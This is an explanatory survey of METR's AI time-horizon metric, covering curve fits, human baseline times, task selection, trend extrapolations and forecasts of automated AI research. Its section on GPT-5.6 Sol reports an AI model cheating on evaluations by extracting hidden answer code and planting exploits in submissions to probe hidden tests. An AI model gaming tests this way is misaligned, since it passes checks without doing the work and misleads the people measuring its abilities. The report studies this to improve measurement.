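In this example, the 99% horizons from the logistic and Weibull curves differ by a factor of five. Ord gives a factor of twenty for the fitted curves and concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, which is more than METR has in its whole suite. Hamilton thinks that telling the two curves apart by their failure rates on easy tasks would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

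Failures on short tasks can also raise a model's 50% horizon. In the table at the start of this section, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 12 hours to 9 when Barry turns all its failures on short tasks into successes. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so even a few failures there flatten the fit, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper, which lowers the 50% horizon and nearly doubles the 80% horizon to over two hours. Across the alternative curves Barry tried, 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 35% and 80% horizons rose by up to 100%.

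### Do agents get safer as they go on?

Hamilton and Ord took a k below 1 to mean that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. The curve can't show this, because it averages over tasks of unequal difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 8 hours on half of the tasks and 1 hour on the other half, with a constant failure rate within each task. It completes 71% of one-hour tasks and 25% of eight-hour tasks, and nearly all the eight-hour tasks it completes are from the easier half. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, it would complete only 0.71⁸, or about 6%, of eight-hour tasks. The failure rate therefore seems to fall over time even though it is constant within each task.

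Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that any Weibull curve with k below 1 could come from a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates, and so could any of METR's curves whose β is at most 1 on the natural-logarithm scale.

Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, two successes in two attempts at a one-hour task are exactly as likely as one success at a two-hour task, even if the tasks differ in difficulty (in the example above, both probabilities are 55%). If double successes are more common than single successes at the two-hour task, this suggests that the failure rate rises during a task. If they are less common, this suggests that it falls.

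Zhao found no model in METR's data whose repeated runs showed a falling rate. For all five frontier models in the original suite, the runs suggested a rising rate. The results for the newer suite are less clear. When Zhao used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, the data couldn't rule out a constant or falling rate for any of the ten frontier models. The method also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that a long task behaves like a short one that goes on for longer. METR's data can't confirm either assumption.

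So it is still unclear whether agents tend to recover from their mistakes or compound them. This matters for explaining the failures, but less for estimating horizons, which depend only on the average success rate at each task length.

### From human time to difficulty

The finding that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time comes from an analysis that Drew Nguyen and Fithian published in October 2026, covering METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced METR's straight line with a spline, a curve made of smoothly joined pieces that can bend where the data require it:

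$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

Here α is the AI's ability and f is the spline that converts human time into difficulty. All the AIs share the same f and β. A more elaborate version uses item response theory and gives each task its own difficulty, which varies around the value f predicts. Tasks from the same family share part of that variation.

Outside the flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes, the spline is close to straight. To check the result, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted their models to four-fifths of the task families and predicted results on the rest. Both versions scored better than a straight line on all 12 accuracy measures they used.

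Most of the improvement came from six AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of their new horizons fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest AIs, all the fitted curves are nearly the same. The reanalysis therefore changes how to interpret progress around the time of GPT-4 more than it changes the latest horizons.

METR's chart may be closer to a plot of general ability on these tasks, with minutes as labels, because METR's straight line cuts through the flat stretch. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their ability estimates α to minutes, the results matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own recalculated horizons did. The labels are reasonably accurate for tasks of up to about a day. Nobody has checked them for tasks that take a month, where difficulty might rise much faster or slower with task length.

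Tasks of the same length also vary widely in difficulty. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for AI as an average task 4.7 times as long. This variation affects the 80% horizon. An AI may succeed 80% of the time on a two-hour task of average difficulty but much less often on a two-hour task picked at random, because the hardest tasks lower the average success rate.

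Kwa read Moss's results as giving Claude Opus 4.5 an 80% horizon of about 110 minutes for average tasks and 5 minutes for randomly chosen ones. METR's own figure was 42 minutes. Moss first argued that METR's method measured success on average tasks, but withdrew the claim after Kwa and Barry replied that METR fits its curve to all the tasks at each length, so its result is closer to success on a random task.

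Barry's model, which also estimates success on random tasks, gives recent models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspects that Moss's figures are so low because some human times are only researchers' estimates, and Moss's model treats errors in those estimates as real differences in difficulty. If he is right, the 5-minute figure is too pessimistic, but the disagreement shows how little the data constrain success rates, even at 80%.

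### Who timed the tasks

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, considers the human times the weakest part of the method. For HCAST, the set that supplies most of the tasks longer than a minute, METR recruited 140 people, mostly through its staff's professional networks. They typically had more than three years' experience or a degree from one of the world's top 100 universities. The original suite had about three successful attempts per HCAST task. Witkin argues that so few people from one social network can't represent software engineers in general. He also objects that METR paid them by the hour, which rewarded slow work.

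METR also paid bonuses, which weakens the objection about pay. The bonus for completing a task was half a person's hourly rate times the average time people spent on it, and the bonus for being fastest was the full rate times that average. If a task took four hours on average and a person earned $80 an hour, working an extra hour brought in $80 but put the $320 bonus for being fastest at risk. The small number of attempts is a more serious problem. Barry estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, so an estimate based on only one or two attempts could be far off.

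In METR's January note, Kwa concedes part of the criticism. Top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the baseliners, so using their times would shorten the horizons. Using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would lengthen them, because it would raise the average times by about 25%. Counting failed attempts would also raise the times, but METR left failures out because people often failed for reasons Kwa considers irrelevant to a task's length. He thinks different conventions could change horizons by a factor of more than 1.25.

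His main defence is that such errors shift all the horizons together and hardly affect the doubling time. Even an error that grows with task length has a limited effect, because the tasks span a factor of about 10,000, or 13 doublings. Suppose METR has the shortest tasks right but overestimates the longest by a factor of three. That adds 1.6 doublings to the 13, so growth over the whole range looks about 12% faster than it really is.

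This defence is weaker for recent growth. Between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled about six times, so an error of 1.6 doublings over that period would account for more than a quarter of the measured growth. The long tasks also have the least human data. Kwa reports a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that METR could misjudge the acceleration of 2025 if its estimates for long tasks are systematically off.

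For 29% of the 228 tasks, an expert estimated the time because METR couldn't get a usable one from baseliners. Barry finds that 80% of these estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* casts doubt on the estimates because METR's dataset gives 18 hours for the easy version of the contributor's task and 10 hours for the hard version.

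Errors like these tend to make the 50% horizons of the strongest models too long. The longest times in a noisy set of measurements are more likely to be overestimates than underestimates, and the strongest models' horizons depend on the tasks with the longest times. When Barry capped every task at 8 hours, recent models' horizons fell by 10–15%. He also added artificial noise to the human times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%, though he couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from 0 to 60%. For models before Claude Opus 4.5, the noise had no substantial effect on 50% horizons.

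More timed attempts would help, but they are expensive. Lee calculates that a single attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to make the attempt.

### Which tasks are in the suite

Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed Claude Opus 4.6's original estimate from 14.5 hours to about 8 or 20 hours. Estimates for earlier models also depended on few tasks. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours in 2025, when the frontier horizons were in that range. The fitted curve gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of 59 minutes, although the model succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours. It never succeeded on tasks of two to four hours.

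A model may also have seen some tasks or their solutions in training. Witkin identified 35 HCAST task families in the original suite and found that 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public tasks. METR later counted 34 public tasks in the newer suite, about 15% of the total. Leaving them out changed most models' 50% horizons by only 5–10%, so memorised answers probably don't explain the overall trend.

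Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception, with the 40% reduction in the table at the start of the section. Nearly all of the reduction came from the RE-Bench tasks, where Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. On one task, the success rate rose from 0% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks. Barry believes the model was simply good at optimisation problems, which make up RE-Bench. If so, the 12 hours partly reflect how many optimisation problems METR included.

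Horizons vary much more than this between kinds of work. Kwa reports that horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for visual computer use, where the agent must interpret what is on a screen, are 40 to 100 times shorter. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so if both horizons doubled every 207 days, computer use would be three to four years behind software. Kwa estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes.

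In some domains a time horizon may not mean much. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between the price of a job and a model's success rate. Price should roughly follow the hours an engineer needs, and Kwa doesn't know why there is no correlation. Nguyen and Fithian also cite a study by Mertens and colleagues in which human time poorly predicted AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If success hardly falls as tasks get longer, the fitted curve is too flat to give a precise 50% horizon.

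*The "Length" of "Horizons"* argues that difficulty can't be measured in time, even in principle. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail through the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. This argument is a good reason not to use one horizon for all abilities. It is weaker within METR's software tasks, where the time a task takes humans predicts AI success well.

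The post's other objection is that developers can train models on exactly the kind of task that a program can check. This objection applies to software too, and METR responded to it with its judgement tasks of November 2026. Kwa agrees that the problem is hard to avoid, since any task a program can grade can also become a training environment.

Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks for "messiness", using 16 features that make real work harder. Witkin points out that no model in the 2025 paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and he thinks this should have been the headline result. But one commenter on *The "Length" of "Horizons"* notes that the trend was similar for the messier and tidier tasks. The ratings are therefore a reason to expect models to succeed less often on real work, but little evidence that they are improving at it more slowly.

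### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

METR's standard method counts reward hacks and other cheating as failures. This rule made little difference while cheating was rare. But in June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same kind of agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

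The horizon then depended almost entirely on how METR scored those runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failure | 11.3 h | 5–40 h |
| Leave out | 71 h | 13–11,400 h |
| Count as success | over 270 h | – |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of 4.6 doublings. Even at the 89-day doubling time, that is more than a year of progress.

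Each of the three ways to treat a cheating run has a problem. Counting it as a failure can underestimate the agent's ability, because the agent might also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives credit for work the agent didn't do. Leaving it out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for a strong model, which is why the upper end of the interval is more than a year of round-the-clock work. METR adds that the wording of the prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the horizon also depends on that wording.

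METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It instead used other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research work.

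## Extending the time-horizon trend

By May 2026 the longest horizon on METR's chart was 16 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Forecasters are usually more interested in tasks that take a person a month or a year. A work-month is about 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings above 16 hours, and a work-year is about 2,000 hours, or 7.0 doublings. Turning those doublings into dates requires a curve for the horizon's growth, and forecasters disagree about which one to use.

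### Three curves

On an exponential curve, every doubling takes the same time T. If h₀ is the horizon today and t is the time from now, then

$$h(t) = h_0 \cdot 2^{t/T}$$

Some forecasters expect each doubling to take a fixed fraction less time than the one before. If the first takes T and each later one takes r times as long as its predecessor, then n doublings take

$$t_n = T(1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{n-1}) = T\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

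As n grows, rⁿ shrinks towards zero, so even infinitely many doublings take only T/(1 − r). The horizon therefore becomes infinite at a finite date t*:

$$h(t) = h_0\left(1-\frac{t}{t^*}\right)^{-\kappa}, \qquad t^* = \frac{T}{1-r}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1/r)}$$

An infinite horizon would mean that no task is too long for the system.

An S-shaped curve has a ceiling L instead:

$$h(t) = \frac{L}{1 + (L/h_0 - 1)\,2^{-t/T}}$$

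Far below the ceiling L, the logistic curve is almost the same as the exponential. The horizon grows fastest in hours at the inflection point, when it reaches half of L, and then levels off.

The table extends these curves from a horizon of 16 hours on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The first three doubling times are close to METR's estimates for different suites and periods.

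| Curve | Time to 167 hours | Time to 2,000 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential, doubling every 196 days | 663 days (January 2028) | 1,365 days (January 2030) |
| Exponential, every 110 days | 372 days (April 2027) | 766 days (May 2028) |
| Exponential, every 89 days | 301 days (February 2027) | 620 days (December 2027) |
| First doubling 110 days, each one 10% shorter | 330 days (March 2027) | 572 days (October 2027) |
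| S-curve, 110 days at first, ceiling of 1,000 hours | 399 days (May 2027) | never |

The last two curves both start with a doubling time of about 110 days and reach a work-month within ten weeks of each other, so observing the next tenfold increase would give a forecaster little evidence about which is right. The accelerating curve reaches a work-year eight months later, while the other never does. The accelerating curve becomes infinite after 1,100 days, in April 2029. By then the plain 110-day exponential would have reached about 16,000 hours, or eight work-years.

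There are two main reasons to expect the trend to accelerate. First, AI may speed up AI research. Second, longer projects are easier to divide among workers, as Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster now at METR, argues in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). Several people can hardly share an hour of debugging, but they can easily share a month-long project, and they nearly always share a year-long one. An AI that can do 80-hour tasks might therefore manage far larger projects by splitting them among copies of itself. Cotra doubts this will work completely, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could itself be a two-month task.

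A colleague of hers proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. For the tasks METR has used so far, this is about the same as the time one person needs. For longer tasks the two could diverge, and the horizon's growth could then speed up when measured in one person's hours but continue at its old rate when measured in team time.

### A constant penalty

Requiring more reliable results lowers the horizon, but it may not delay the forecast date by much. If the 80% horizon is always a fifth of the 50% horizon, in line with Kwa and colleagues' results, it reaches any given length log₂5 ≈ 2.3 doublings later. If the horizon doubles every 110 days, the delay is 255 days, whether the target horizon is a month or a year.

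If the 80% horizon is always a fifth of the 50% horizon, the delay between the two reaching a given length depends on the curve. On the accelerating curve, the delay shrinks from 167 days for a work-month to 115 days for a work-year, and both horizons become infinite on the same day. On the S-curve, the delay grows. If the 50% horizon has a ceiling of 1,000 hours, the 80% horizon can't exceed 200 hours, and it reaches a work-month 512 days after the 50% horizon does.

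### The case for levelling off

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data support levelling off about as well as they support exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and estimated its inflection point at June 6, 2025, eight months before their paper came out. The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. Kwa and colleagues had also tried an S-curve, but the inflection point in their fit was far in the future.

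That comparison favours the S-curve by construction, and Ge and colleagues caution that the two fits aren't directly comparable. METR fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon, so an error by a factor of two counts equally for GPT-2 and GPT-5. Ge and colleagues fitted and scored the S-curve on the horizon itself, so GPT-2's two-second horizon has almost no effect and the result depends on a handful of models from 2025. The S-curve also has three adjustable parameters where the exponential has two, and neither was tested on new models in the paper.

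Later models show that this particular S-curve was wrong. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which in this fit was June 2025. The best models then had horizons of between one and a half and two hours on the original suite, so the curve should level off at three to four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in the fit, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on that suite. Its interval was wide, but Claude Mythos Preview later reached at least 16 hours, and the effect of changing suites is much too small to explain a gap of that size.

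The paper's more interesting proposal is that the exponential consists of several S-curves, one for each new technique. Ge and colleagues write the horizon as a product:

$$h(t) = \gamma_1\, b(t)\,\big(1 + \gamma_2\, r(t)\big)$$

Here b is the ability of the base model, r is the contribution of training it to reason step by step (zero for models without this training), and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. The idea is that base models improved exponentially until further scaling became too expensive, and that reasoning, which OpenAI's o1 introduced in 2024, then kept the total rising.

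Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as each curve flattens, and levels off after the last inflection point. In their fit, the base curve has its inflection point in November 2024 and the reasoning curve in June 2026. Continued exponential growth would then require another breakthrough.

The paper's evidence for this version is weak. The squared error is 204 with S-curves for b and r, and 2,875 with exponentials. But METR's simple exponential, which is a limiting case of the exponential version with γ₂ close to zero, has an error of only 340. The 2,875 must therefore come mostly from fitting the model to success on individual tasks and then scoring it on horizons. The paper presents neither curve as a forecast and treats continued exponential growth as plausible too.

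The product model does predict that if b is nearly flat by June 2026 and r is halfway up, the horizon can only about double after that without a new technique. The first evidence comes from METR's November 2026 update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that horizons are still doubling every 3.6 months and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a work week, up to 2.5 times Claude Mythos Preview's 16 hours. This comparison is too rough to refute the product model, because the task suites differ and 16 hours was only a lower bound, but growth had not visibly slowed by November.

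### Four curves through the same data

Moss's reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, compares the curves more evenly. It estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, and then tries four shapes for how ability grows over time. A straight line in ability corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon. A quadratic curve accelerates, a power law can do either, and the fourth shape levels off. On the newer suite, with data up to GPT-5.2, all four predicted left-out results about equally well. Their forecasts for 50% horizons are very different:

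| Shape of ability | One month (95% interval) | 125 years (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

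The straight line and the quadratic reach a one-month time horizon at dates 10 months apart. For a horizon of 125 years, which Moss takes from one version of the AI Futures Project's forecast, the dates are 31 months apart. He also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. The data hardly changed the range of dates he had assumed at the start, so they contain almost no information about when, or whether, the horizon would become infinite.

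The fitted power law grows faster than an exponential, although the model also allowed for slower growth. Moss concludes that the data don't support slower growth under that model. But the levelling-off curve fits as well as the others, so this is weak evidence of acceleration.

METR's Thomas Kwa replied that the full series back to GPT-2 would probably rule out some of the shapes. He expected a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law to fit best. When Moss added the older data, the fits were still nearly equal. However, the long series has a kink shortly before Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024), which none of his smooth curves follows well. A forecaster has to decide whether the kink marks a lasting change of pace, and that decision affects the forecast date as much as the choice between a straight line and a power law.

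Moss also argued that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, which METR's statisticians dispute. Even if he is right, the effect on dates is limited. Requiring 80% success on a random task instead of an average one delays the one-month horizon by 20 months if ability follows the linear trend and by 11 months if it follows the quadratic.

### When computing power sets the pace

These curves all extrapolate progress as if time caused it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) instead relates the horizon to computing power (compute). Compute has grown exponentially alongside the horizon since 2019, but companies may be unable to sustain that rate through 2030.

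In their model, the horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the quality of the algorithms A, so Y = F(AC) for some function F. If a new algorithm gets the same result from half the compute, A doubles. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which use an amount of compute E:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

The positive number λ sets how much extra experiments help, and a positive β means that ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ/A^β. This rate is steady only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so it settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E.

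Let g stand for a growth rate, and let ε be the percentage increase in the horizon from 1% more training compute. If training and experiments keep constant shares of total compute, then

$$g_{\text{horizon}} = \varepsilon\,(g_C + g_A) = \varepsilon\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g_{\text{compute}}$$

From 2019 to 2025, both the horizon and compute grew at roughly constant rates, so ε must have been roughly constant. If ε stays constant, the horizon's growth rate will remain proportional to compute's, and halving compute's growth rate will double the horizon's doubling time.

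To test this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Algorithms barely differ within a family, so if ε is constant, the logarithm of the horizon should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. One common slope explained 91% of the remaining variation across 30 data points, and 95% after a correction for models trained with an inefficient mix of size and data. But the researchers estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks, and the points flatten somewhat at the top. The researchers don't consider the result decisive.

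One forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. The 50% horizon then reaches one month in 2033 instead of 2029, and the 80% horizon reaches it seven years later than the simple trend predicts. The delay is longer at 80% because more of the doublings fall in the slow period. If the 80% horizon is a fifth as long as the 50% horizon, it lags by 2.3 doublings, which take 1.3 years at a 207-day doubling time but 2.6 years if compute grows half as fast.

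The model's main weakness is its assumption that only compute limits the search for better algorithms. This excludes a software-only singularity, in which AIs that do research improve AI ever faster without more hardware. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and sketch a version of the model that includes research labour. That version gives the same answer if growth in labour slows along with growth in compute, which is plausible for human researchers but much less so if AI does the research.

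Growth has also sped up since 2024 without a matching increase in compute growth. The post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* attributes this to reinforcement learning, which improved models while still taking a small share of training compute. Its author expected the doubling time to return to 7 months from about 3.5 in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share. The 3.6-month doubling time in Faisal's report suggests this had not happened by November 2026.

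METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also challenges the compute model. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), as measured by Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI.

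If so, capability growth isn't simply proportional to the growth of training compute. Whitfill and colleagues' model also counts compute for experiments, so the finding doesn't fully refute it. Outsiders can't examine the finding closely, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A compute slowdown would probably still delay AI reaching long time horizons, but a seven-year delay requires AI to contribute little to its own development.

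### What horizon would an automated coder need?

The best-known forecasts that use time horizons come from the AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024. In its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI automates coding in 2027. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reports that the group's revised model, from December 2025, puts its milestones about three years later.

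The group later forecast the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They estimate when it will arrive by choosing the time horizon it would need and extending the trend to that length. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo lowered the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

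Kokotajlo reduced the requirement from three years to one because of his impression of one model, which brought his date forward by 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new pace. His median also depends on the doublings getting shorter. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of a little over an hour, about 11 doublings short of a work-year. At a constant four months per doubling, the horizon would reach a work-year in the autumn of 2029, more than a year after his median.

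By August the group had lost some confidence in this method. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) says it is unclear what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. One reason for doubt is that METR's horizon is based on success rates on self-contained tasks, while an engineering team also has to decide what to build and keep a large system working. The possible requirements also vary widely. Raising the required horizon from one year to 125 years adds about seven doublings, or 28 months at four months per doubling.

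The group therefore gave more weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. The simplest forecast based on uplift assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one, and a required uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. Raising the required uplift to 32, the median in the group's full model, adds less than four months.

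With uplift, the bigger problem is estimating the present value. Kokotajlo's lower bound is 1.04, from a METR study whose figure METR itself thinks is too low, while Anthropic employees reported an average of 4 in April 2026. Starting from 1.04 instead of 2 would move the date to 2030. Horizons, uplift and company revenue gave similar dates, which the AI Futures Project found encouraging. This agreement isn't strong evidence, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods and concede that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

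The largest revision came in November 2026, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. All the authors now expect this in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They interpret METR's estimates to mean that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

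The simple extrapolations the group lists in November extend trends in research judgement, employees' reports of their own productivity, and the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs. None uses time horizons. They give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The group's full model gives a median of February 2027 when restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, and a later median when the runs must also match a smaller speed-up in May.

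Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, agrees in *Quickly, There's No Time* that timelines should shorten. But he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He also thinks forecasters should have made many of these updates months earlier. The November update cites METR's report as its biggest single source, so its forecast depends heavily on evidence from one company, much of which the public can't see.

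### How past forecasts have done

On January 14, 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon at the end of that year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. She started from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours and assumed two doublings a year, which gives 20 hours. She then raised the figure to 24 because the trend might have sped up.

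Five weeks later, METR published its first estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, which it later corrected to about 12 hours. The model had succeeded at least once on 14 of the suite's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. Cotra wrote that her forecast already looked much too low, and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year if anyone could measure it. She thought she would have done better to extrapolate from the previous year alone. The trend since 2024 would have given 43 hours, and the trend within 2025 would have given 54.

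If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about 40 hours, as Faisal's report implies, the frontier had already reached her 80th percentile in early September. Doubling every 3.6 months for another 119 days would bring it to about 85 hours by the end of December, well above her January median and somewhat below her revised guess. Measured in time, the January error is smaller than it looks, because growing from 24 hours to 85 takes less than seven months at that pace.

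The same figure can be used to roughly check the exponentials. Starting from 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025, a 196-day doubling time predicts about 15 hours for early September 2026, a 110-day doubling time predicts 32 hours, and an 89-day one predicts 48 hours. The recent trends were clearly better guides than the long one. METR's first published trend, which had a doubling time of about seven months, would have given just over 6 hours when extended from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour in February 2025. But one second-hand figure from a new suite isn't enough to determine which of the faster rates is right.

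*AI 2027*, by contrast, overestimated growth in the time horizon. Its accelerating curve put the 80% horizon at about four hours by the end of 2025, as a commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted when GPT-5 came out with a horizon of only 25 minutes. In November, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 27 minutes on the same suite, about a ninth of the forecast. These results are good evidence against that particular curve, but they are consistent with one that accelerates later or more gently.

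Kokotajlo and his colleagues also grade the scenario as a whole, and judged events to be moving at about 65% of its pace in April 2026 and at 70–90% in August. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mainly from benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while uplift was at only 17% of the predicted level. In November Lifland and colleagues put the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. The grade depends heavily on the choice of measure. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that both the scenario and METR's trend overshoot what AI can do in companies' real research.

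A forecaster can also misjudge how well a time horizon carries over to other tasks. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt writes that he had expected horizons on software tasks that are easy to check to be about four times as long as on METR's suite. They now seem to be about 20 times as long, and he considers a factor well above 100 plausible. On tasks chosen at random from inside AI companies, he thinks horizons are a half to a third as long as on METR's suite.

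Checks like these are still rare. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, because without them nobody can tell whether a forecaster's 80% intervals contain the true value 80% of the time. Most of the forecasts for one-month and one-year horizons won't resolve before 2027, and METR will need much longer tasks to resolve them.

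## The share of qualified people an AI matches on hard tasks

The human share is the fraction of a reference group whose results an AI equals or beats on the same tasks under the same conditions. An evaluator chooses the tasks and the group, such as licensed lawyers. If 100 lawyers take an exam and the AI scores at least as high as 62 of them, its human share is 62%. A time horizon uses people to measure how long tasks are, but it doesn't compare their success rate with the AI's. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person about 12 hours. A skilled person might succeed at those tasks more or less often.

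The main argument for this unit is that it can carry over from one test to the next. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, point out that a human average on one benchmark is of little use once a harder one replaces it. Unlike a raw score of 62%, "at least as good as 62% of lawyers" could in principle mean the same thing on an old exam and a new one.

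Measuring the share of specialists an AI "equals or beats" can be misleading when a task has only two outcomes. If 5% of specialists can solve a problem, an AI that fails it still scores 95%, because it ties with the specialists who can't solve it either. Counting only the specialists the AI beats gives 0% for failing and 95% for solving. Counting each tie as half a win gives 47.5% for failing and 97.5% for solving.

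### Proposals and their reference groups

Researchers have proposed several versions of the human share, and none has become standard. In an early version described in *AI Evaluation* (2014), a system is super-human at a task if it does better than most people and strong super-human if it does better than everyone. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" (2023) uses percentiles. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people do. The framework rates systems on performance and generality, and *On the Evaluation of Engineering Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) lists its levels as Emerging, Competent, Expert, Virtuoso and Superhuman. Competent means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, Expert at least the 90th and Virtuoso at least the 99th, according to *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System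 2 Fusion* (2024). On this scale, the chess computer Deep Blue is Virtuoso only at chess.

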